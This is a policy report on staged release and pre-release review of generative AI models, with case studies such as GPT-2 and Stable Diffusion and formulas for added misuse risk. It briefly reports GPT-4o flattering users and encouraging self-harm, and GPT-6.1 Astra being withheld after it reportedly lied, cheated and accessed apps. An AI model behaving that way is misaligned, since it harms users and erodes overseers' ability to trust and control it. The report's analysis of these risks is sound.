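# Staged Release and Pre-Release Review of Generative Models in Science, Speech, Image and Video

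## Generative models and the ways of releasing them

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large stock of existing examples and produces new content that fits them, such as text, speech, pictures, video, or the design of a molecule. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines generative AI in roughly this way. A developer can keep a finished model private, show it to a few testers, offer it through a website, or post the files for anyone to copy. Staged release means opening a model in steps, with time between them to find and fix problems. Pre-release review is the assessment of a model's possible harms and benefits that informs the decision to release, restrict or withhold it. The best-known early case involved OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019, but developers now face the same decisions with models that produce very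 different things.

### Proteins, speech, images and video

Proteins carry out many of the functions of living cells, and what a protein can do depends largely on its shape. *RFdiffusion3 now available* (Institute for Protein Design, 2025) describes a model that designs new proteins to a user's specifications, whereas the better-known AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. A user can specify a DNA molecule, and RFdiffusion3 proposes a complete protein to bind to it, with a new structure and sequence. It places individual atoms by diffusion, a technique that turns random noise into an ordered result step by step.

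Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) describes a text-to-speech model that turns a written script into up to 90 minutes of conversation among up to four speakers. The model also uses diffusion, to generate fine acoustic detail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) covers a model that generates images, works from sketches, and changes the setting or style of an existing image while keeping more of its details. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) describes Google's model as generating and editing video from any mix of text, images, audio and video.

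The protein design model RFdiffusion3 and Microsoft's text-to-speech model VibeVoice were both released openly in the second half of 2025. David Baker, who directs the Institute for Protein Design, argued that discovery speeds up when researchers "from São Paulo to Nairobi" can download the same code. Microsoft removed VibeVoice's code eleven days after publishing it because it found people using the tool in ways that did not fit its stated purpose. A fake recording can hurt a particular person as soon as somebody hears it, whereas somebody must make the molecule before a harmful protein design can hurt anyone. It is therefore unclear whether one review process can serve both kinds of model.

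### Weights and hosted access

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's help, so much of the argument about release is about who gets a copy of them.

Under hosted access, the developer runs the model on its own servers and gives no one outside a copy. People use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses the policy term for this arrangement, structured access, and notes that it lets the developer enforce rules of use, monitor use, and revoke access.

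A host can revoke access to a model by shutting it down entirely. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* states that the company closed the website and app of its video generator Sora on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end of the API. OpenAI did not give safety as the reason, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the closure to a narrower company focus and a shortage of computing power. The case is therefore evidence that a host can withdraw a model, but it is little evidence of when a host would do so to prevent harm.

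Developers can also make smaller corrections to a model they host. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights it published later that year. People were downloading the model more than three million times a month, and although OpenAI could stop offering it, it could not change or withdraw the copies they already had.

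VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model, shows the same problem on a small scale. Microsoft took down the code, but its page still links to the weights of one version, and another user has re-uploaded a larger version to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The terms on that page prohibit imitating a real person's voice without explicit, recorded consent, but Microsoft cannot check whether someone with a private copy follows them.

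Bengio and colleagues judge that taking a model off the big hosting sites is still a real obstacle to casual malicious users, though a determined one can usually find a stored or re-posted copy. A developer that hosts its own model can fix a fault for every user at once, but, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, a fix to published weights helps only where other developers choose to install it. Those developers can also undo safety training by accident, since further training on harmless data sometimes weakens it.

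Some users are better served by a private copy than by hosted access. A researcher can repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later, without the risk that a host will change or withdraw the model. A hospital or law firm can keep sensitive data on its premises instead of sending it to a host.

### The gradient of release

The field usually classifies release methods using a scale by Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted generative systems from 2018 to 2022 by how their developers first released them, and arranged the methods in six levels from fully closed to fully open. She separates two kinds of hosted access, the app and the API, because they differ a good deal in what an outsider can learn. The examples below are mostly hers, but DeepSeek R1 is a later model that Bengio and colleagues use in an updated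 version of the scale.

| Level | Example | The developer | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Gopher, a DeepMind language model | Keeps complete control, and loses the faults that outsiders would have found | See only what the developer chooses to publish |
| Gradual or staged | Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in 2022 | Gains time to watch for abuse and study harms, but must stop the later stages from leaking | May get in early as partners; otherwise they wait |
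| Hosted | Midjourney, an image generator | Can revoke access, and pays for the servers | Can enter prompts and look at the results, and not much more |
| Cloud or API | GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, in 2020 | Can track accounts and cap the number of outputs | Can test through code, and sometimes retrain the model, without seeing the weights |
| Downloadable | DeepSeek R1, a language model | Gains other people's improvements, and loses monitoring and recall | Can examine and alter the model, though often without its training data |
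| Fully open | GPT-J, a language model from the EleutherAI collective | Gives up control over who uses the model | Can study the data and code as well, and try to rebuild the model |

Releases further down the table are easier for outsiders to scrutinise but harder to control. Solaiman also considers power, which a simple scale of danger would miss. Few organisations can afford to train large models, and a closed release leaves those few to decide what the model is for, whose values it reflects, and which faults the public hears about. For example, a company that publishes only chosen samples can show animals and human silhouettes but leave out recognisable people, and outsiders then cannot test how the model depicts them.

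With an app, a researcher mostly types requests and reads the answers. An API lets the researcher send requests from a program, and careful testing can then reveal facts the developer never published. For example, EleutherAI's testing software made it possible to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models from OpenAI's API alone. An API does not give access to the weights, so a downloadable model is better for studying why the model produces an answer or how easily a stranger could remove its safety training.

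People can use a downloadable model only if they have a machine that can run it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) therefore separate release, which is whether a developer makes something available, from access, which is whether people can use it in practice. They calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta lets people download, needs at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total, not counting the servers. A language model with 8 billion weights, they note, can run on a personal computer, and the re-uploaded VibeVoice model is only slightly larger, at about 9 billion. The "downloadable" level on the gradient thus doesn't show whether a model is too expensive for a university department to run or can run on a decent desktop.

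Gating, the practice of choosing who gets access, does not fit neatly on the scale of release levels because a developer can gate an app, an API or a download. It works best where the developer can still revoke access. Gating a download is less reliable because approved users can pass the files to colleagues, although Solaiman thinks it is still a worthwhile barrier.

The other is staged release, in which a developer moves along the scale in steps. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, planned to offer a hosted model before publishing the weights, but someone leaked the weights twelve days after the hosted release began. Bengio and colleagues leave staging off their version of the scale and treat it as a precaution to take before publishing weights. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of sixteen prominent open-weight models, six of them image or video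 generators, and found no mention of staged deployment in any. They warn that the lack of a mention does not prove a developer skipped the step. Stable Diffusion is an example, since it is one of the sixteen and the paper they checked for it dates from 2021, before the release.

Developers can stage a release by function instead of following Solaiman's levels. When Google launched Gemini Omni Flash in May 2026, it opened the model to paying subscribers but held back speech editing, The Next Web reported.

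Sources disagree about which models belong at the top of the scale in the table. Solaiman counts BLOOM, a language model built by more than a thousand researchers, as fully open. Bengio and colleagues put it one level lower because its licence forbids certain uses. A model's level can also change after its first release. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, for example, went from hosted access to an API after seven months. Release practices across the industry have shifted too. Solaiman found large companies closing their models after 2019, but in 2025 DeepSeek and Alibaba released strong open-weight models, and OpenAI released its first since GPT-2.

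### Red teaming, system cards, trusted testers and filters

Nearly every account of a release mentions red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system cause harm so that the developer can fix the faults they find. For Gemini Omni Flash, Google DeepMind used specialist teams from outside the group that built the model, and added automated attacks to test more than people can.

A system card is a developer's published account of a system's risks, tests and safeguards. It grew out of the datasheet, which describes training data, and the model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes model cards as summaries of essential information, including known limitations. OpenAI publishes system cards for different kinds of products, and its *Deployment safety* page lists one for an image generator next to one for GPT-6 Cyber. Because the developer writes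 the card and decides what goes in it, the card is a useful record of what the company tested but a poor substitute for an outside audit.

Trusted testers are people or organisations that get access to a model before the public does, under agreed conditions. The developer can learn from this small group how people use the model while there is still time to change its safeguards or the developer's plans. Some testers do red teaming, while others use the model for their own work and run into problems nobody was looking for.

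Filters are automatic checks that can block a request to a model (input filters) or its result (output filters). In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes a separate model that checks the text and pictures going in, then checks the finished image before the user sees it. Video needs more checking. For Sora 2, OpenAI ran its classifiers over prompts, output frames and transcripts of the sound. Developers have to decide what counts as harmful, and their choices can seem odd to outsiders. Solaiman notes that Stable Diffusion's filter mainly blocked sexual images and let violence and gore through. These choices matter much less for a downloaded model, because the user can switch the filter off.

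## What staged release means and when it works

In May 2019, three months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI began to describe the model's release as staged. In an update to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it defined staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The gaps between releases were meant to give people time to study each model, discuss what it meant for society, and see what harm or good it had done. Each stage was a different model, starting with the smallest. Developers now use the term more loosely, and a stage can also mean opening a model to more users or adding a function.

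### Size, audience and function

Staging by size suits a developer that publishes weights. The developer trains a model at several sizes and publishes the weakest first, so everyone can see a mild form of a problem before the strong form is available. But the developer cannot fix a version it has already published. If OpenAI learned something worrying from how people used a small GPT-2, it could only reconsider releasing the next size up.

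In staging by audience, a developer releases the same model to progressively larger groups, typically testers, then paying customers, then everyone. For example, OpenAI opened the app for its video generator Sora 2 by invitation. A developer that hosts the model can fix it before the next group gets access.

Staging by function opens the safer uses of a model first. A speech company might offer a few preset voices before it lets customers clone new ones, as OpenAI did with its Voice Engine model. But the developer learns little from the early stage about the function it is holding back. People who listen to a preset voice will report mispronounced names, but the developer won't learn from them how often a customer would clone an ex-partner's voice without asking. It has to let somebody clone voices to find out, so staging by function usually needs a small group of testers as well.

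Developers can combine these methods. In May 2019, OpenAI released the second-smallest GPT-2 model to the public while partners in AI and security research studied the two larger ones.

### Delays, lasting limits and publicity

A release is staged if people outside the company are using some version of the model, the developer means to widen access, and what happens in the meantime can change the next step. A delay is different because nobody outside the company is using the model. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, but said it would release it eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Such a pause leaves more time for tests inside the company, but it cannot show what outside users will do with the model.

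Under a permanent restriction, some outsiders can use the model, but the developer does not plan to add more. Restricting a specialist tool to vetted laboratories may be sensible, but it is not staged release, and the developer should justify it on different grounds. In a publicity preview, the company shows only selected samples, and outsiders cannot use the model.

It can be hard to tell at the time whether a company is restricting a model or beginning a staged release. Based only on OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, GPT-2 looked more like a restriction. OpenAI wrote that it was not releasing the trained model and was publishing a much smaller one as an experiment. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but not to publish anything more. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes the switch to "staged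 release" in May as a revision of OpenAI's stance, and reports that some researchers had dismissed the original decision as a publicity stunt.

The same ambiguity came up in September 2026, when Google withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the public "for now" and gave it to a selected group, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. The wording suggests that this was one stage of a release, but it doesn't commit Google to a further stage.

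### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in a text by training on eight million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and could write passages that stayed coherent for a page or more, though OpenAI found it usually took a few tries to get a good one. The company worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abusive posts. It published the model in four sizes over nine months.

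| 2019 | Weights in the public model | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far, and a legal agreement that other organisations could use to share models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A trained detector for GPT-2 text |

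Between stages, OpenAI ran its own studies and shared the unreleased models with outside researchers. By August it had four partners. Cornell University studied how easily computer-written disinformation fools people, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether GPT-2's text was still detectable after the model was trained further on specialised material.

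OpenAI also watched for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) sorts potential misusers into three tiers: amateurs with few resources, people able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence of misuse. It could have missed misuse, because people ran GPT-2 on their own machines, where OpenAI could not see them, and the company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

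The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was possible. They trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got models that could write propaganda for each. This was a demonstration by experts, and it doesn't show how many extremists would have made the effort.

The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen some of the GPT-2 samples from a larger batch, to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work, so the 72% figure partly reflects human selection. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

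In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the 355-million-weight model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72, and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small gain from the last step made it more inclined to publish the full model. The earlier gain, from the May model to the August one, was more than three times as large, at 0.65 points against 0.19. By this measure, most of the increase in risk had already happened before OpenAI decided whether to release the full model.

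Detection was less reassuring. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company did not consider good enough for the detector to be used on its own. In August it had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The difference matters because most online writing is written by people. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human writing, a site with 100,000 human-written posts a day will wrongly flag 5,000 of them. At an error rate of 0.01%, it would flag ten.

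### What critics said at the time

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for publishing the model, because that side of the argument had received little careful thought. It did not claim that OpenAI had made the wrong choice. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, nor people so dependent on social media, in response to those who pointed out that society had survived Photoshop.

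By August, Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, had recreated GPT-2 and made the result open source. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools available for detecting text that the same models had written.

OpenAI's results partly support Cohen. In November the company reported that text from larger models was harder to detect, but that detectors trained on such text became more accurate. Outside researchers had been able to train detectors on OpenAI's published samples since May, about 250,000 for each model and setting, so they could do some of this work without the model. But OpenAI also found that accuracy depended heavily on the method used to generate the text, and that further training of the model made detection harder. Researchers needed the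 model itself to study either effect freely, and only the partners had it.

Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging had not been very useful for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate, but it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual approach but questioned the fanfare. His institute had staged the release of its own language model, Grover. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, whose members included OpenAI, called the release a useful experiment because it got researchers to debate how to publish risky work.

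### The argument for staging

The case for staging rests on four premises:

1. Early use reveals faults that the developer's own tests missed.
2. The developer can act on what it learns.
3. Early use does little harm.
4. Nobody else releases an equivalent model in the meantime.

Suppose, for illustration, that an image generator has a fault that would cause 1,000 harmful incidents if the developer released the model to everyone at once. The developer instead starts with a small group that accounts for 5% of all use. Incidents rise in proportion to use, so 50 happen in this first stage. The developer has a 60% chance of spotting the fault during that stage and, if it does, an 80% chance of fixing the fault completely before releasing the model to everyone else.

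The chance of both spotting and fixing the fault is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Staging therefore avoids, on average, 48% of the remaining 950 incidents. That is 456 incidents avoided and 544 left. In general:

incidents avoided = N × (1 − s) × d × f

Here N is the number of incidents without staging, s is the first stage's share of use, d is the chance of spotting the fault, and f is the chance of fixing it once spotted.

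The average of 544 incidents is a little misleading, because no single release would produce that number. In 48% of cases, only the first 50 incidents happen. In the other 52%, the developer misses the fault or fails to fix it, and all 1,000 happen, most of them later than they would have without staging. If the weights leak at the start, people can run copies that the developer cannot repair, and staging prevents almost none of the incidents.

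The formula treats the size of the first stage and the chance of spotting the fault as separate numbers, but they are connected. A smaller stage does less harm and also gives the developer less to notice. Suppose each incident has the same independent chance of alerting the developer. For 50 incidents to give a 60% chance of discovery, that chance must be about 1.8% per incident. The same invented model then gives different results for different first stages:

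| First stage's share of use | Incidents in that stage | Chance of spotting the fault | Incidents avoided on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 17% | 133 |
| 5% | 50 | 60% | 456 |
| 15% | 150 | 94% | 636 |
| 50% | 500 | Almost 100% | 400 |

A very cautious first stage does worst in this example because the developer learns too little before opening the model to everyone. Real developers can improve their chances of finding problems without adding users, for instance by making problems easier to report or by checking more of the output.

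### What early users reveal

Stability AI wrote in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day with the model. But testing on this scale is informative only if the testers include people likely to misuse the model after release.

The main objection to relying on trusted testers is that they have reasons to behave that an anonymous user with a private copy does not. They have agreed to conditions, the developer often knows who they are, and they want to keep their access. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that users of the message board 4chan got hold of Stable Diffusion before its release date and made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. Trusted testers are unlikely to show the developer how common such misuse will be.

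Suppose the fault in the invented example matters only to hostile users, and the chance that well-behaved testers spot it is 10% instead of 60%. Staging then avoids 76 incidents, about a sixth as many as before. Hiring red teamers to act as attackers helps, but a small team with a deadline will not think of everything that a large, motivated public will. A stage of ordinary use is much better at exposing faults that people run into by accident, because trusted testers run into those too.

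Some harms also appear too slowly for a short stage to reveal them. Solaiman notes that stages have no standard length, and that serious research on a system's social effects generally takes many weeks or months, sometimes years. A two-week preview can show that a filter fails on certain requests, but not whether people have come to trust photographs less.

### Acting on what a stage reveals

The second premise is easiest to satisfy when the developer hosts the model, since it can fix the only copy. A developer that plans to publish the weights can still host the model first, as *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) recommends for video generators. The developer would offer a beta test, or let customers adapt the model through an API, and watch for patterns of misuse. If people were making sexual videos of real people, the developer could try "unlearning" (further training meant to remove an ability)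 before publishing the weights.

The developer also has to be willing to change its plans. Stability AI wrote that its testers' images had given it numerous insights, but the same announcement already promised a public release "soon" and did not describe any result that would postpone it.

How much harm early use does depends on who the early users are and how bad a single incident can be. Solaiman and colleagues point out that easier access brings in more users, including more malicious ones, and affects the developer's ability to intervene, which is a good reason to start small. But the first 5% of users may cause more than 5% of the harm if the people most eager to abuse a model sign up first.

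Staged release is harder to rely on when the possible harm is severe. A developer can tolerate a few offensive pictures and learn from them, but it cannot wait for an incident that kills many people to reveal a fault. Staging helps with that kind of danger only if milder warning signs come first, and a developer cannot safely assume that they will.

### Copies and leaks

OpenAI wrote in February 2019 that some researchers could already reproduce GPT-2, and that its release strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first. By its August update, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. None had publicly released a full-size version, and some had deliberately held back. Hugging Face had adopted a similar staged release, as had the Allen Institute with the University of Washington.

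This cooperation probably gained some time, but it depended on everyone choosing to take part. Before the end of August, MIT Technology Review had quoted Cohen on his open-source recreation of GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI still published its full model, explaining that it had kept to its plan so that the AI community would have a test case of a complete staged release. By then the last stage was more useful as practice for future releases than as protection against misuse of GPT-2.

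The delay before somebody publishes an equivalent model varies a good deal. OpenAI described GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, in 2020, and comparable openly published models appeared about two years later. A lead that long gives a developer time for a useful first stage, provided nobody leaks the weights.

Stability AI unveiled Stable Diffusion in early August 2022, according to Fortune (2024). In the first stage, the company hosted the model, and its announcement also offered the weights through Hugging Face to researchers who had been given access. The weights leaked twelve days into the hosted release. Emad Mostaque, the company's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate", according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters (2022).

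The AI Incident Database dates the 4chan leak to 17 August, and Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, dates the official public release to 22 August. If both dates are right, the leak shortened the first stage by only about five days, from a planned length of less than three weeks. It also removed Stability AI's chance to change its mind about the release. But even without the leak, the plan left very little time to study how people would abuse the model and do something about it.

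Meta had a similar experience in 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models. It invited researchers to apply for the weights, and *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a 4chan user soon posted a link to the entire package. Both cases suggest that a developer should treat a limited release of weights as likely to become public. A hosted stage is less likely to leak, since someone would have to steal the files from the developer or its servers.

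### A head start for defenders

Staging can also help when the developer learns nothing new about the model. If a model is good at finding security flaws, the people who maintain important software can use it to fix their systems before criminals get access to the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to businesses first in September 2026 so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

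*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats this choice as a game between a defender and an attacker. A public release gives both the newest model, while an early release to the defender alone leaves the attacker with the previous generation. The paper compares five language models and finds that the benefit of early release depends on the gap between the new model and the old one. Even a very strong model gives defenders little advantage if it barely improves on its predecessor, because attackers already have something almost as good.

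The inputs to the calculation are uncertain, so the paper draws them at random 150 times for each pair of successive models and counts how often the head start gives the better result. Its comparison still assumes that the attacker stays a generation behind. If the new model leaks, or a rival publishes one just as good, the defender loses this advantage. Defenders also have to use the time, since early access doesn't protect a hospital that takes six months to install an update.

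### Deciding when to move on

OpenAI gave reasons for each step of GPT-2's release but never set a threshold for taking the next one. In May 2019 it listed factors it had weighed, including how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others might publish an equivalent, and how much demand there was for good uses, though it was still uncertain about some of them. It came closer to a criterion in August, when it said it planned to publish the full model within a few months but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change the plan. It did not specify how serious either would have to be.

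OpenAI cited the Cornell credibility scores as a reason to go ahead with a later release, which is good evidence that work done between stages influenced that decision. However, the company was already planning the release, so the GPT-2 case does not show whether OpenAI would have stopped if the results had been bad.

Some of the limited releases of 2026 had even less time to produce such evidence. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that access would widen beyond the first organisations "in the coming days". For the earlier GPT-5.6, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reported that OpenAI hoped to go further than a small group of partners if everything went well with them. That condition is loose, and outsiders cannot check whether a release has met it.

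OpenAI did reverse a decision later that September, when it chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But OpenAI had found the problems in internal testing, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The case is evidence that a review before release can stop a model, but it does not show that early outside users can.

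A developer could make a staged release easier to judge by publishing its conditions for wider access before the first stage begins. For an image generator, it might promise to wait at least six weeks, and to open the model to everyone only if outside testers get past the filter for sexual images of real people in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. These numbers are invented, and choosing good ones would be difficult. But if the developer opened the model after testers got past the filter in one in fifty attempts, everyone would know that it had broken its own rule.

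## Misuse, unintended consequences and added risk

A release rule such as "testers get past the filter in fewer than one in a thousand attempts" measures how well a safeguard works. To estimate how much harm its failures would do, a developer also has to know who will use the model, what they want from it, and what they could do without it.

Misuse is harm that a user intends. For example, a scammer misuses a speech model by cloning a young man's voice to call his grandmother and ask for money. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds the condition that the user acts "against the intent of the developer", so its definition excludes harm that a developer builds a model to cause.

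An unintended consequence is harm that neither the developer nor the user intends. Suppose a teacher asks an image generator for a poster about hospitals, and every doctor in it is a man. The poster might discourage girls in the class from studying medicine, even though nobody meant it to. No single person or group is responsible for some unintended harms. The same paper calls these structural risks. An example would be a slow loss of trust in photographs.

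### Two kinds of evidence

A developer assessing misuse needs to identify who would misuse the model and how. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) recommends that reviewers begin by naming the likely attackers, their resources and their method, because a lone hacker works differently from a state. Testing the model can show that it will write a convincing scam letter, but not how many people want one or what happens after they send it.

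To find unintended consequences, developers need to study ordinary users. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) point out that most tests examine a model in isolation. Such tests can show that a model gives false information, but not whether users believe it or whether some groups believe it more readily than others. Google DeepMind has therefore added experiments with people to its methods. It also looked at how people had used earlier models and concluded that many would ask about medicine, jobs and current affairs.

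The harm from a model's wrong predictions depends on how many of them users catch, as well as on its error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes 1,000 predictions about proteins and gets 50 wrong. If biologists catch 40 of the errors, the other ten lead to wasted experiments. If they catch only 20, the same model leads to 30 wasted experiments. A more accurate model could do more damage than one that wastes ten experiments if biologists trusted it too much. If it made 30 errors and they caught only six, 24 experiments would be wasted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of over-reliance automation bias.

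Unintended consequences are also harder to study before a release, because a red team can imitate a scammer but can't reproduce the habits of a million people. Weidinger and colleagues describe this as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's effects best once it is in wide use, when it is harder to change.

### Cases near the line

Someone uses a video generator to make a captioned video of a bridge collapsing, to amuse a few friends. A stranger sees it without the caption, takes it for news and drives an hour out of the way. The maker meant no harm, so this is an unintended consequence. If a second person cuts off the caption and reposts the video to cause a panic, that is misuse, even if they have never used the generator. The developer's review has to cover people who pass the video on as well as those who make it.

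A user who is careless about another person's consent is harder to classify. Suppose a man clones a colleague's voice for a birthday joke without asking her. He doesn't intend to hurt her, so by the definition her distress is an unintended consequence. But unlike the biologist, he chose to do the thing that wronged her. The two-way split lacks the middle category that criminal law calls recklessness, which covers people who see a risk of harm and take it anyway.

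A review may overlook the user who uploads a colleague's voice without consent but means no harm. A list of likely attackers will include fraudsters and stalkers but probably not this user, and researchers studying how ordinary people use the product may never ask them whose voices they uploaded. Safeguarding against this kind of misuse is less of a problem, because a consent check built to stop fraudsters will probably stop well-meaning users more reliably than fraudsters, since well-meaning users have little reason to work around it.

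### A formula for added risk

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Added risk, which most of the literature calls marginal risk, is the part that a release creates beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. For misuse, a simple version is:

added harm = n × (p₁ − p₀) × h, summed over groups of actors

Here n is the number of people in a group who would try to cause the harm, p₁ is their chance of success with the new model, p₀ is their chance without it, and h is the harm done by each success.

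Take an invented case with 10,000 would-be scammers and a loss of $11,000 each time one succeeds. With a new voice-cloning tool, 2.0% of them succeed. The added harm depends on how well they would have done with the tools they already had:

| Chance of success without the new tool | Successes without it | Successes with it | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 180 | 200 | $220,000 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 200 | $1,650,000 |

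Victims lose $2.2 million in both rows, but the tool adds seven and a half times as much harm in one as in the other. A reviewer who looked only at the new tool and its 200 successful scams could not see that difference.

Each group needs its own line because even a small group can add large losses. Suppose there are also 200 professional scammers, who take $50,000 from each victim and whose success rate rises from 30% to 31%. Their two additional successes add $100,000 in losses, nearly half as much as the 10,000 amateurs add in the first row.

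Added risk should be reported as an absolute amount, not a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means many more deaths than a 5% rise in shark deaths. Similarly, a tool that quadruples a very rare crime may do less harm than one that makes a common crime slightly easier.

The formula also works for unintended consequences if n is the number of ordinary users and the two probabilities are their chances of coming to harm. But then the probabilities have to come from studies of people who mean well.

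### Where the numbers come from

Researchers usually estimate the difference between p₁ and p₀ with an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a comparison group attempts it without, perhaps using only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two such studies of language models and biological attacks. Neither found that the models gave people significantly more access to the relevant information than the internet did. Even a large gain in access might have changed p₁ very little, because information may not have been the main obstacle.

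An uplift study keeps the number of attackers fixed, and so does the formula above. Real tools can change it. If the new voice cloner is so easy to use that it attracts 2,000 more scammers, 12,000 people try and 240 succeed. Losses rise from $1.98 million to $2.64 million, and the added harm is $660,000 instead of $220,000. (Some of the newcomers may have given up another kind of fraud to do this, which would bring the figure down.)

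*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. It estimates every factor first with little or no use of AI and then with it. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the total risk. No single factor was mainly responsible for the increase, which suggests that a formula allowing only the chance of success to change will often underestimate the risk.

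The other factors are harder to estimate. Nine security experts gave figures for one of the scenarios, discussed them, and then revised them. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. They published the numbers partly so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is harder when one person writes "significant risk" and another "moderate risk".

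This approach suits harms with a clear sequence of events. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. A gradual loss of trust in photographs would be just as hard to model, since nobody knows what to count as one success.

### The framework for open models

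Much of the current debate goes back to the 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, who were writing about models with published weights. They thought that people were arguing past each other because each study of misuse covered only part of the question. They proposed six steps for a complete analysis:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
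3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the added risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third and fifth steps are easy to forget. An email filter may catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. If so, a large number of machine-written messages adds less harm than it seems to. Defences can also improve after a release, which lowers p₁.

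Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong. They then applied the steps for assessing added risk to two cases. They judged the added risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without consent, even though people had long been able to make them with Photoshop.

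The finding about security flaws describes early 2024 and is now dated. By December 2025, Murray and colleagues could cite real cases in which AI had meaningfully helped hackers. The two papers also use different baselines, so their conclusions could both be true of the same model at the same time. Kapoor and colleagues compared open models with everything else available, including closed models, whereas Murray and colleagues compared attackers who use AI with attackers who hardly use it.

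### Choosing a baseline

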